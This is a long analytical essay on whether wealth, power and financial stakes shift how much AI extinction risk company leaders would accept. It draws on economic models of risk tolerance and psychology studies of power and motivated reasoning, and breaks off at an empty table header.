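At an event in June 2023, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor of management at Yale, asked 119 chief executives, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, whether AI could destroy humanity. According to CNN, 34% said it could do so within ten years, another 8% said within five, and the other 58% said that this could never happen and that they were not worried. The group was closely divided, even though all of them were powerful and most were presumably rich. But nearly all of them ran companies that use AI rather than build it, and the guests at one event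 are not a random sample of chief executives. The word "could" also covers anything from a tiny chance to a near certainty.

Researchers have trouble getting interviews with AI leaders. According to Moreira and colleagues, Struckman and Kupiec approached more than a hundred of the first people to sign a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training and obtained 21 interviews. Those signatories had already chosen to speak publicly about the risk. Leaders who are less worried, or who have lawyers preparing a stock market listing, are likely to be even harder to interview.

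Existing polls measure hopes and worries about AI separately. A useful survey would ask leaders and the public the same question about a trade-off, such as the highest risk of extinction they would accept in return for a cure for most cancers. A billionaire and a truck driver who are both "somewhat concerned" could answer very differently, especially if the billionaire owned part of the company that sold the cure.

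## How wealth changes what a person stands to gain and lose

Someone with $20 billion can already buy almost anything, so another fortune would hardly make their life more comfortable. But if AI killed everyone, they would lose a very pleasant life. This suggests that billionaires should accept less extinction risk than other people, and that a forecaster who uses the general population's risk tolerance to estimate the leaders' should adjust the estimate downward. The argument assumes that leaders want money to spend, and that money is the main thing they could gain from AI.

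### Why the rich pay more to stay alive

Each extra dollar a person spends improves their life less than the one before. An extra $10,000 a year would transform the life of a family that lives on $20,000, but a family that spends $2 million might not notice it. Rich people therefore give up less when they spend a given sum on safety, and they tend to buy more of it.

Economists measure how people trade money against their risk of death using the value of a statistical life. It is the amount of money people give up for a small cut in that risk, divided by the size of the cut. If workers accept $960 a year less for a job with a 1 in 10,000 lower chance of a fatal accident, the value is $960 / 0.0001, or $9.6 million. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) uses this figure for the United States. Because the value describes choices about small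 risks, it is not the amount of money for which anyone would agree to die.

The value rises with income, but economists disagree about how fast. Viscusi and Masterman analyzed 68 wage studies and found that 10% more income was associated with a value 5% to 7% higher in the United States and slightly more than 10% higher elsewhere. They also cite a study by Costa and Kahn, who looked at changes in workers' incomes over time and found that the value rose 15% to 17% for each 10% increase in income.

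How fast the value of life rises with consumption matters because a successful AI company makes its owners richer in proportion to what they already own. For someone who consumes 1,000 times as much as an ordinary person, a tenfold increase is worth 1,000 times as many dollars. If they also value their life at 1,000 times the ordinary figure, they face the same choice as everyone else. They have a reason to be more cautious only if the value of life rises faster than consumption.

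The American estimates, which taken literally imply that rich people should be bolder, come from ordinary workers, and the pattern can't continue all the way up to billionaires. The Stanford economist Charles Jones estimated in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that a year of life is worth about six times what the average American consumes in a year. If the value of life kept rising more slowly than consumption, at the rate the American estimates imply, a year of life would be worth less than a year's spending for anyone who consumed more than about 90 times the average. Such a person would refuse to give up a year's spending to live through that year, which makes no sense because they couldn't spend the money if they died.

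### Jones's model of the gamble

Jones built a model that weighs faster economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. He wrote it for a whole society, but a simple version works for one person. Let u(c) stand for how good a year of life is for someone who consumes c, on a scale where death counts as zero. If AI goes well, the person consumes k times as much, and with probability d it kills them. They accept the gamble if

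(1 − d) × u(kc) > u(c)

so the largest risk they will accept is 1 − u(c)/u(kc).

An ordinary person has c = 1 and u = 6, which matches Jones's estimate of what a year of life is worth. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Jones mainly compares two curves. On the logarithmic curve, u(c) = 6 + ln c, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7. On the capped curve, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, every doubling halves the remaining distance to an upper limit of 7.

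Suppose AI would multiply everyone's consumption by ten. On the logarithmic curve, the value of an ordinary person's life would rise from 6 to 8.3, so they would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%. The table compares them with someone who consumes 1,000 times as much. Its top row, which is not from Jones, shows the result if the value of life rises in exact proportion to consumption.

| Curve | Largest risk, ordinary person | Largest risk, rich person | Value of the rich person's statistical life |
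|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × c^(1/6) | 32% | 32% | $9.6 billion |
| 6 + ln c (logarithmic) | 28% | 15% | $21 billion |
| 7 − 1/c (capped) | 13% | 0.013% | $11 trillion |

The capped curve makes rich people extremely cautious because their lives are already almost as good as money can make them. A tenfold increase in wealth would take the rich person from 6.999 to 6.9999, so they would be risking a life worth almost 7 to gain 0.0009. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 0.014%. On the logarithmic curve, a tenfold increase adds 2.3 to anyone's life, and the rich person is more cautious only because they have more to lose.

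On either curve, an ordinary person would permanently give up about 6% of their consumption to avoid a single 1% risk of death. The rich person would give up 12% on the logarithmic curve and almost 99% on the capped one. Because the two curves are nearly the same for ordinary people, a forecaster can't use studies of ordinary workers to determine which curve applies to a billionaire.

For a whole society, Jones assumed that AI would make the economy grow by 10% a year and, purely for illustration, that using it would carry a 1% risk of extinction each year. A society with the logarithmic curve should use the AI for 40 years, which would make it 55 times richer if it survived but carry a one in three chance of extinction. A society with the capped curve should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57% richer and the total risk would have reached 4%. If the annual risk were 2%,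 a society with either curve should not use the AI at all.

Many economists prefer curves with a cap, and Jones found it unappealing that without one, almost any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth. But even if a capped curve suits society, it may not describe the people who decide whether to deploy advanced AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that they may be a few individuals with exceptionally low aversion to risk, and suggests representing that possibility with an uncapped curve. Such a selection effect could cancel the caution that wealth would otherwise produce.

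### Longer lives

AI might also cure diseases and slow ageing, and extra years of life don't lose their value as a person gets richer, the way extra money does. Suppose AI would double a person's remaining years, L, without changing how much they consume. If d is the chance that AI kills them and u(c) is the value they get from a year of consumption, they accept the gamble when (1 − d) × 2L × u(c) is greater than L × u(c). L and u(c) cancel out, so rich and poor alike would accept any risk of death below 50%.

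If AI would both double lifespans and multiply consumption by ten, the highest acceptable risk on the capped curve is 57% for the ordinary person and 50% for the rich one. The rich person's limit was a thousand times lower when only money was at stake. In Jones's more detailed model, which gives less weight to distant years, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, while making consumption infinite without saving any lives raises it only to 7.1%.

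In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 by keeping their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

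Bostrom doubts that most people value their thousandth year as much as their next one. He writes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, even for an extra $10,000. He allows for this by using a curve from health economics. When the curve is applied to remaining years, the highest acceptable risk of death falls from 50% to 40% for a doubled lifespan, but is still 93% for 1,400 years. The conclusion that people should accept enormous risks therefore depends mostly on whether superintelligence would make such long lives possible and whether it is the only way to get them.

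Age changes the calculation more than wealth does. If AI would give everyone another hundred years, a 30-year-old who otherwise has 50 years left should accept a risk of up to 50%, while a 75-year-old with 12 years left should accept up to 88%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon than people who are comfortable and secure. The controlling owners of the AI companies are rich and range in age from their thirties to 55. If they wanted only a long and pleasant life for themselves, they should be in less of a hurry than the average adult.

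A healthy, middle-aged AI leader can't justify rushing by his own wish to live longer, unless he thinks that safety research achieves very little or that a rival would go ahead anyway. A 50-year-old American man has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of dying in the next year. If a year of safety research would reduce the extinction risk from 10% to 8%, waiting would expose him to a half-point risk of dying first but lower the extinction risk by two points. He would therefore be more likely to get the very long life that AI might make possible if he waited. An 85-year-old man, whose chance of dying within the year is about 1 in 10, would be better off going ahead.

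### Rank, control and a place in history

Very rich people behave as though they want money for more than spending. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (2000), the economist Christopher Carroll examined American surveys from 1983 to 1995 and found that the richest 1% of households did not noticeably run down their wealth in old age. They also didn't seem to be saving mainly for their children. Only 4% of them named leaving an inheritance among their five most important reasons to save, and almost no rich, elderly people without children said they usually spent more than their income.

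Carroll concluded that the rich either value wealth for its own sake or value something that unspent wealth gives them, such as power, status or the ability to endow a foundation. He quoted the oil tycoon H. L. Hunt, who called money "just a way of keeping score". Carroll thought that most other people would behave the same way if they were as rich, which fits the view that AI leaders are ordinary people in an unusual position.

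His mathematical example assumes that the benefits of spending level off, as on Jones's capped curve, while the benefits of unspent wealth keep growing, as on the logarithmic one. Someone with one unit of wealth spends all of it, while someone with 1,000 units spends 31 and keeps the rest. To multiply their wealth by ten, the richer person would accept up to a 14% risk of death. If they cared only about spending, they would accept a risk of about 0.01%.

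Elon Musk has said that he wants wealth for the control it gives him. In October 2025 he asked Tesla's shareholders for a pay package worth up to $1 trillion in stock, which would raise his stake from 13% to nearly 29%. "It's not like I'm going to go spend the money," he told investors, according to Fortune (2025). He wanted a "strong influence" over the "robot army" that Tesla might build. Musk was trying to win a vote, so he had a reason to say he wanted to guide a dangerous technology rather than get richer, but he is obviously right that he couldn't spend a trillion dollars.

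As AI improves, wealth could buy far more influence over the future. A rich person who wants to achieve something difficult today has to find talented people and persuade them to help. They would no longer need to if they owned machines that could do most jobs.

Power may have diminishing returns for most people. Someone who suddenly received $10 million would probably invest it and relax rather than gamble it on a small chance of $10 trillion. But AI leaders don't represent everyone who has had that choice, because those who were content with $10 million have mostly retired, while the people who run frontier AI companies kept working long after they could afford to stop.

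Fame can have a similar effect. Suppose the rich person on the capped curve would value being remembered as the creator of superintelligence at a tenth of everything else in their life. The chance of that fame would raise their limit from 0.013% to 9%. An ordinary person might want it just as much but doesn't have the opportunity to earn it. Rank can also discourage a leader from stopping, because a rival may then become the most important person in the industry.

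### Larger gains and smaller losses

The calculations so far assume that AI multiplies everyone's consumption by the same amount, but the owner of a successful AI company would gain far more than other citizens. Suppose AI doubles an ordinary citizen's consumption and multiplies the owner's by 100. On the logarithmic curve, the citizen accepts a risk of up to 10% and the owner up to 26%. The owner would be more cautious than the citizen if offered the same gamble, but he accepts more risk here because his potential gain is so much larger. He would accept more risk than the citizen even if AI multiplied his consumption by only four and a half.

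On the capped curve, the owner's larger share makes almost no difference. The owner still refuses any risk above 0.014%, while the citizen accepts a risk of up to 8%. A large stake in the company therefore gives someone a selfish reason to gamble only if they still have important uses for more money, or want it for a reason other than spending.

Wealth also protects people from many of the lesser harms that AI might cause. Suppose that, if AI doesn't kill everyone, an ordinary worker has a two-in-three chance of doubling her consumption and a one-in-three chance of losing her job and half her consumption. On the capped curve, her expected benefit is zero, so she should refuse any risk of extinction. But an owner who lost half his fortune would barely notice it in his daily life.

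This may help explain why job losses worry the public much more than they worry AI experts, who have well-paid work. Two people who agree on the chance of extinction and fear death equally could still reasonably disagree about whether to slow AI down. Money offers less protection against the worst outcomes. A stocked bunker might save a billionaire from an engineered virus, but not from an AI that killed everyone.

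### How a leader might reveal their motives

The correction for wealth could therefore go in either direction. Two founders with $20 billion each could have the same income, house and shares, and one might refuse a risk of 0.02% while the other accepted 14%. The difference depends on why each wants more, which income data doesn't show.

AI leaders' behaviour is more informative when they can give up money without giving up control. Anthropic's founders would keep most of their voting power even after giving away the stock they have pledged. This suggests that they care more about control than about personal consumption. It doesn't show why they want control, since an altruist and someone who enjoyed power would both want to keep the votes. Musk's request is harder to interpret because the votes he wanted came with an enormous amount of money.

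Another test of a leader's motives is whether he minds who builds superintelligence. A leader who wants a longer life, or cures for everyone, should be glad if a more careful rival builds it first, while one who wants fame or control should not. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. If a leader kept such a promise even when it badly hurt his own company, that would be better evidence of his motives than any interview.

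Leaders also show what they value when they risk their own lives. In July 2021 Richard Branson and Jeff Bezos each flew on a spacecraft that his own company had built, and Bezos's had never carried people before. Historically, about one crewed spaceflight in a hundred had killed someone. Nobody knows what risk the two men thought they were taking, but a billionaire on the capped curve who cared only about consumption would have flown only if he thought the risk was tiny. They evidently wanted something that money alone couldn't give them. But thousands of other billionaires have never tried to go to space, so the two flights are evidence only of what some rich people want.

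It would also help to ask leaders directly, if they answered honestly. Researchers could ask for the highest extinction risk they would accept in return for ten times as much wealth, a doubled lifespan, or being the person who built superintelligence. If a leader answered 0.01%, 40% and 0.01%, wealth would have made them unwilling to risk much for more money, but they would still risk a lot for medicine that extended their life. If the last answer were 10%, a forecaster should worry that the leader would take risks for fame.

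### A selfish calculation and one that counts everyone

The discussion so far has covered only a leader's personal gains and losses. A leader who counted everyone equally would use the average person's instead. If every living person faced the same gamble, both calculations would give the same answer, because population size cancels out in Jones's model. The answers differ when the leader has more to gain than other people, or less to fear from losing a job.

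The loss to society from a risk of extinction can be far larger than the loss to a rich individual. A 1% risk means 3.4 million expected deaths in the United States alone. At $9.6 million each, that is a loss of about $33 trillion, roughly a year's output of the American economy. If the rich person in the table valued their own life at $21 billion, they would count the same risk as a loss of about $210 million. A founder could make more than that from a 2% rise in the value of a $20 billion stake. A purely selfish founder would ignore the other deaths, which are an externality.

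Returns diminish much more slowly for altruism than for consumption, since a second billion dollars spent on preventing malaria may save almost as many lives as the first. This gives a generous founder a reason to want a larger fortune, but not to risk extinction for it. If a founder gave away $16 billion and saved one life for every $5,000, he would save 3.2 million lives. A 0.04% risk of killing eight billion people amounts to the same number of expected deaths. To justify a larger risk, an altruist would have to count the benefits of AI itself, such as cures for everyone, because his donations would not be enough.

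Governments don't need unusual moral views to take such risks seriously. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that if people value their lives at about $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, which is more than the economy produces per person in a year. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of national income every year on reducing the risk from AI is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

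People who care about future generations have far more to lose from extinction, and usually more reason to be careful. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk in Jones's model falls towards zero as the distant future counts for more. If AI also lengthens lives, the model can give the opposite answer, because future people would live longer too. A planner who wanted as many years of human life as possible would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan permanently, which many people would find monstrous. Jones notes that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases.

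An online essay, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, concludes that leaders who are selfish but want to survive should be willing to take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk. Suppose humanity should accept a risk of at most 2%, while a leader will accept up to 14%. If the risk is 20%, the leader waits. If safety researchers then reduce it to 10%, the leader goes ahead, and everyone faces a 10% risk that they would not have faced if the research had failed.

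## Whether wealth, power or a stake in the outcome changes judgement

Before leaders can weigh the risk of extinction against a longer life or a place in history, they have to estimate that risk, for example at 10%. If money or authority lowers their estimate, leaders with ordinary values and good information could accept a gamble they would have refused before they got the job.

Power, wealth and a stake in the outcome usually occur together, but a person can have some without the others. A founder who retires gives up power over the company but can keep their wealth. An Anthropic engineer with shares has a stake in the company's success but no vote on what it builds. Researchers can separate the effects of the three by assigning one of them at random, or by finding people who got it by luck.

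### Power

Most psychological research on power starts from the approach-inhibition theory, which Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson set out in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). Powerful people have more access to rewards, such as money and praise, and fewer people can punish them. The paper argues that powerful people therefore notice what they might gain and act on it, while people without power watch for threats and hold back. If the theory is right, giving someone control of an AI company should make them more aware of AI's benefits and less aware of its dangers.

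To make people feel powerful or powerless in the laboratory, psychologists usually ask them to spend a few minutes writing about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. Other experimenters make one participant a manager and another a subordinate, put words about authority in a puzzle, or ask people to stand in an expansive pose.

In *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (2006), Anderson and Adam Galinsky reported five studies that used some of these methods, along with questionnaires. People who felt powerful, or had just remembered being powerful, were more optimistic about risks and more willing to take them, such as by having unprotected sex or revealing their interests in a negotiation. Their optimism about the risks, rather than confidence in their own abilities, seemed to explain their behaviour.

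Power also seemed to make people think they could control chance in experiments by Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues (*Illusory Control*, 2008). They offered 38 students a prize for predicting the roll of a die. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll the die themselves rather than let the experimenter do it, compared with 69% of a control group and 58% of those who had recalled lacking power. In another experiment, participants with the role of manager felt more control than subordinates over things that neither could affect, and this feeling helped to explain why they were more optimistic.

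Galinsky and colleagues argued in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006) that power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. They asked 57 students to recall a time when they had power or a time when they lacked it, and then to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. A third of those who recalled having power drew the E the right way round for themselves, and so backwards for anyone facing them, compared with 12% of those who recalled lacking it.

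These findings have a poor replication record. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an academic database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Galinsky's work, and that attempt failed. It repeated a different experiment from the same paper, in which participants judged whether someone without their inside knowledge would notice that a message was sarcastic. The original gap between the powerful and powerless groups was 0.77 standard deviations. With 2,969 new participants it was 0.03, which could easily be chance. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead experiment in person and online. Their combined result was compatible with no effect, or with a moderate effect in either direction.

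Power posing has not replicated reliably either. Dana Carney and colleagues reported in 2010 that 86% of people who had held expansive poses took a gamble, compared with 60% of those who had held cramped ones, but they tested only 42 people. Two later attempts failed and one had mixed results, according to FORRT's *Power Posing*. In one of the failures, posture had no effect on gambling, and expansive poses made people feel less powerful. Puzzles with hidden words may be the least reliable method. Independent teams made 52 attempts to reproduce the effects of incidental cues like these, and none found a significant effect in the original direction.

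The central idea of Keltner's theory, that power makes people pursue rewards, also failed a test recorded in FORRT's *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*. The original researchers replied in *Social and Personal Power* that a change in the instructions could explain the failure. Other defenders of the recall method say it works only if people can easily remember having power. The claim that power makes people with mixed feelings more hesitant failed a test too, recorded in FORRT's *From Power to Inaction*. That effect would have been relevant to leaders who are both excited and frightened by AI.

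A reliable difference between people with high and low power could be due entirely to the effects of low power. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies and found that 64% compared the two groups without a neutral group. If remembering powerlessness makes people gloomy and remembering power has no effect, a chief executive should judge risks as an ordinary person does. Posture seems to follow a similar pattern, since a 2022 meta-analysis by Elkjær and colleagues concluded that cramped poses affect people but expansive ones do not.

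Running a company for ten years is also very different from spending ten minutes remembering a time when you were in charge. Founders make consequential decisions every week and see some go wrong, which might make them more careful. But employees who want promotions may soften bad news, so a founder could underestimate a danger even if power hadn't changed his judgement. The failed replications suggest that brief reminders of power have little effect, but years of real power could still have a large effect, a small one or none.

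A few researchers have studied people with real authority. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Bendahan and colleagues put some of their 478 participants in charge of dividing money within a group. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing an option that left the group as a whole worse off, and they did so more often when they had more followers or more options. The experiment measured selfishness rather than beliefs.

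*Effect of Holding Office on the Behavior of Politicians* (Enemark et al., 2016) compared Zambian politicians who narrowly won an election with others who narrowly lost. Luck largely determined which of them held office, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of holding power. The winners were more likely to return favours in experimental games, which suggests that real power can change how people behave without making them more selfish.

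### Wealth

The best-known evidence that wealth corrupts comes from *Higher Social Class Predicts Increased Unethical Behavior* (Piff and colleagues, 2012), which reported seven studies. The researchers watched 274 cars at a junction, where drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut in front of others, and 152 at a pedestrian crossing, where they were less likely to stop. They also asked 129 students to compare themselves with either the poorest or the richest people in America. Those who thought about the poorest, and so felt relatively rich, took an average of 1.17 sweets from a jar that the experimenter said was for children, compared with 0.60 for the others.

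The psychologist Gregory Francis soon pointed out that seven studies of this size would rarely all succeed, even if the effect were real. He estimated the chance at about 2%, which suggests that unsuccessful results had gone unreported. The driving studies have some independent support. Coughenour and colleagues (2020) observed 461 cars and found that the odds of a driver stopping for a pedestrian fell by about 3% for every extra $1,000 in the car's value.

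Contrary to what Piff's results suggest, larger studies have mostly found that people of higher social class are more generous. Korndörfer and colleagues (2015) analysed large surveys from several countries in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* and found that people of higher class were usually more likely to give to charity, volunteer and help others. *Social Class and Prosociality*, a meta-analysis by Wu and colleagues (2025) of 471 studies with more than two million participants, found that they were very slightly more helpful and generous. The correlation was about 0.07, far too small to predict how any individual would behave.

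In an experiment in a Dutch city, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop delivered envelopes containing money to the wrong homes, and rich households returned more of them than poor ones did. The difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the financial pressure on poor households and how much more the money was worth to them. The rich were no kinder but needed the money less, which suggests one reason why richer people might behave better. If that is generally true, a billionaire should be less tempted than other people by a small bribe, but about as tempted by anything he still badly wants.

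Lottery winners provide better evidence about how money affects opinions, because luck determines how much each of them wins. *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution* (Doherty, Gerber and Green, 2006) surveyed 342 American winners. Those who had won more were more hostile to inheritance taxes and somewhat more hostile to government redistribution, but their broader views about inequality were not noticeably different. *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (Powdthavee and Oswald, 2014) followed British people before and after a win. Winners moved towards the Conservatives and became less egalitarian, and larger wins had larger effects. Even the largest wins, however, were modest compared with a technology founder's wealth.

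Money also seems to have a limited effect on how much financial risk people take. In *Windfall Gains and Stock Market Participation* (2021), Briggs and colleagues found that a $150,000 lottery prize made Swedes who owned no shares 12 percentage points more likely to buy some, but had no clear effect on people who already owned shares. No lottery study appears to have asked winners about AI or extinction. The changes researchers have found are mostly in winners' opinions about taxes and redistribution. Winners have more to lose from taxes, so it is hard to say whether wealth changed their judgement or only their financial interests.

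The same problem arises in a study of squatters in Argentina. Some received legal ownership of their land and others did not, for reasons that had little to do with the squatters themselves. Di Tella and colleagues (2007) found that those who received ownership came to favour free markets more than those who did not. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) describes this as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, which means reaching a belief partly because it is useful or pleasant to hold.

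### A stake in the outcome

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein studied motivated reasoning by asking students to bargain over an imaginary lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver after an accident. They randomly assigned one student to each side and gave both the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, each student privately predicted what a real judge had awarded after reading the same material, and earned a reward for being close. Despite this incentive, the plaintiffs' predictions in the early experiments were almost twice the defendants', as Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff reported in *Creating Convergence* (1997).

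The bias seems to depend partly on how people read the evidence. In a 1995 version, 28% of pairs failed to settle when they knew their roles before reading the case, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this comparison and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first. They considered the replication a success, but the effect was much smaller, and one of their statistical tests favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Participants' beliefs shifted roughly half as much as in the original, or a little more.

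Many AI leaders heard the main arguments about extinction before they had companies to protect, and Altman and Musk found those arguments frightening. But they see each new test result already knowing which answer would suit their company. If knowing your stake before you see the evidence matters as much as Babcock's results suggest, leaders are likely to be more biased about their latest model than about the general case for worrying.

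Warning people about the bias did not help. Participants who knew about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. Babcock and colleagues had more success when they had 98 business students bargain, after telling half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case. Listing weaknesses reduced the average gap between the two sides' predictions from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

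The bias can outlast the role. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner asked people who had finished acting as prosecutors or defence lawyers to predict a court's ruling. Their predictions still favoured their old side, even when they could earn a substantial reward for accuracy. A chief executive might therefore keep the beliefs that suited him in the job after he resigns.

Experiments on financial advice bear on the argument that AI leaders must think AI is safe because they would die too if it weren't. Chen and Gesche (2017) paid some advisers a commission for recommending a particular investment. When these advisers later chose investments for themselves, they were 17 percentage points more likely to pick it than advisers who had received no commission. They had apparently persuaded themselves that it was a good investment, and they put their own money at risk. Similarly,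 AI leaders may sincerely believe that AI is safe, but their sincerity is poor evidence of its safety if they are paid to promote it.

Most of these participants were students or online workers who spent about an hour on an unfamiliar task. Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether experienced people would do the same in a setting they cared about, at four international debating competitions. The organisers randomly assigned 473 debaters to argue for or against motions on subjects such as immigration and the regulation of technology companies, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them how likely relevant factual statements were to be true. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

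Debaters rated facts that helped their own side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that other teams arguing for the same side would win. Hearing the opposing arguments for an hour hardly changed either gap, although debaters could list more of those arguments afterwards. Most of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The most experienced debaters were less than half as biased about facts as the others, but just as overconfident in their side.

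The table compares these results with others that Schwardmann and colleagues collected. Effects are in standard deviations.

| What people had a stake in | What changed | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wage negotiation | Opinion of a fair wage | 40 | 0.78 |
| A lawsuit | Prediction of the judge's award | 160 | 0.83 |
| A commission on an investment | Buying it themselves | 99 | 1.15 |
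| A commission, known before or after studying the investment | Belief about which investment the client would prefer | 900 | 1.52 |
| Persuading others face to face that they had done well on a test | Belief about their own score | 688 | 0.31 |
| Persuading others of this in writing | Belief about their own score | 600 | 0.11 |
| A debate | Belief in helpful facts | 473 | 0.26 |
| A debate | Confidence in their side | 473 | 0.23 |

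The effect runs in the same direction across studies, but its size varies. Small laboratory experiments may exaggerate it, because researchers are more likely to publish striking results and to choose topics where there is room for bias. The commission experiment, with 900 people, is an exception. Debaters also have much less at stake than company founders, and they know they may have to argue the opposite case an hour later. Founders make the same case for years to investors, recruits and regulators.

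Experienced managers deceive themselves too. Huffman and colleagues found that managers misremembered feedback about their past performance in ways that kept them overconfident. This may partly explain why so many chief executives are overconfident, although some were probably overconfident before they got the job.

### Whether AI leaders deceive themselves about power

AI leaders say that a careful company has to be among the top developers, or that someone worse will otherwise develop the technology first. They seldom say they want power. Some critics think people tend to do whatever brings them more power, and then sincerely come to believe they are doing it for everyone's benefit. In an online discussion of Anthropic, one such critic thought Amodei could easily press a disastrous button for reasons that seemed public-spirited to him, though the critic did not expect him to consciously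 decide to press it to gain power.

Consistent with this argument, debaters who happened to believe in their assigned side received higher scores, so self-deception may help anyone who has to persuade others. But the experiments on motivated reasoning offered people money, grades or the chance to win a contest, and none offered lasting power over others.

A bigger difficulty is that almost any behaviour fits the argument. Someone who wanted to make AI safe and someone who wanted power would both raise money, hire talented people and seek influence over governments. A clever person would have thoughtful reasons that were hard to dismiss, whether he was right or had deceived himself. Leaders can at least test themselves by imagining the same choice without the rewards. One person who was choosing between well-paid jobs close to the AI industry and starting a small charity noticed that the jobs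 lost all their appeal without the extra money or power.

The main reply to the critic is that people differ in how easily power corrupts them, and that those who resist it tend to build organisations that reward the qualities they don't want to lose. If incentives determined everything, the reply goes, nobody would ever choose to create better incentives. Another participant in a similar discussion added that people who had moved from safety research to building more powerful models mostly seemed to have been comfortable with such work all along, which would be a selection effect rather than corruption.

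People probably do differ in how hard they are to corrupt, but the reply is less reassuring than it seems. The person who made it guessed that only about a quarter of leaders in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible, were hard to corrupt, and that the share was lower in unusually ambitious organisations. Ambitious founders may be more narcissistic than average, and they usually appoint themselves instead of being chosen by a committee.

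Bendahan's second experiment, which followed 240 people over repeated decisions, also suggests that more honest leaders take less at the beginning but that their honesty does not protect them from being corrupted by power. A leader's confidence that he is incorruptible is very weak evidence that he is, since the students whom Babcock warned about bias were also confident that they were unbiased.

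### How much these effects could change an estimate of AI risk

Of the three, a stake in the outcome has the strongest evidence of changing judgement. In many experiments, including one with experienced people in a real competition, randomly assigning people a role shifted their beliefs. The evidence for power is much weaker. There are good reasons to expect years of authority to make someone optimistic, but the experiments that directly support this use methods whose results have often failed to replicate. The case that wealth by itself distorts people's views of risk is the weakest.

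If power has an effect, it probably lowers leaders' estimates of AI risk by making them feel that they can control what happens. It is unclear whether wealth raises or lowers these estimates. A stake in the outcome pushes people towards beliefs that benefit them. The owner of an AI company has a reason to think that his own models are safe and that AI will soon be extremely capable, and he may also have a reason to think that his rivals are dangerous. This bias can also raise estimates of risk, since a researcher who has spent twenty years warning about extinction would find it painful to discover that the danger was small.

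The debating results give a rough idea of the size of the effect. A gap of 7 points means that each side moved about 3.5 points from neutral, for instance from 50% to 46.5%, which lowers the odds by 13%. Lowering the odds by the same proportion would reduce a 10% estimate of extinction risk to just under 9%. An effect as large as the average in the earlier experiments would reduce it to about 6%.

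A bias of this size matters most to someone whose estimate is close to the highest risk they would accept. A leader who refused to accept a risk of 10% or more would go ahead when an unbiased estimate was as high as 11%, or 15% with the larger effect. But the bias would barely affect someone who thought disaster was nearly certain, because even the larger effect would only lower an estimate of 95% to 92%. Motivated reasoning of the strength found in these experiments is therefore too weak to explain why most AI leaders are so much less worried than Yudkowsky. Either they disagree for other reasons, or owning an AI company for years biases people far more than arguing for an afternoon did in these experiments.

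## Whether leaders' statements and positions on regulation follow their interests

The experiments on motivated reasoning lasted hours or days, and researchers can't randomly assign people to run an AI company for ten years. But AI leaders have argued in public about whether AI could kill everyone since at least 2014, while their companies became some of the most valuable in the world. Their statements and actions over that period offer a rough test of whether their positions follow their interests.

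If leaders' stakes in their companies shape their views, we would expect them to admit to less risk as those companies become more valuable, to support rules that mainly burden other companies, and to oppose rules that would burden their own. If their stakes matter little, we would expect their risk estimates to follow events, and we would expect them to sometimes say or do things that lose them customers, money or a lead over their rivals.

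Warning about AI can also serve a leader's interests, which makes it harder to test whether leaders' statements follow those interests. A founder who warns that his product could end civilisation is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. If reassurance and alarm are treated as equally self-serving, no statement could contradict the theory that leaders say what benefits them. What a leader lost by making a statement is therefore usually more informative than how worried he sounded.

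### What six leaders have said since 2014

Most of the statements in the table come from a collection by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, or from one that the journalist Garrison Lovely made in late 2024.

| Leader | On the danger | On rules and limits |
|---|---|---|
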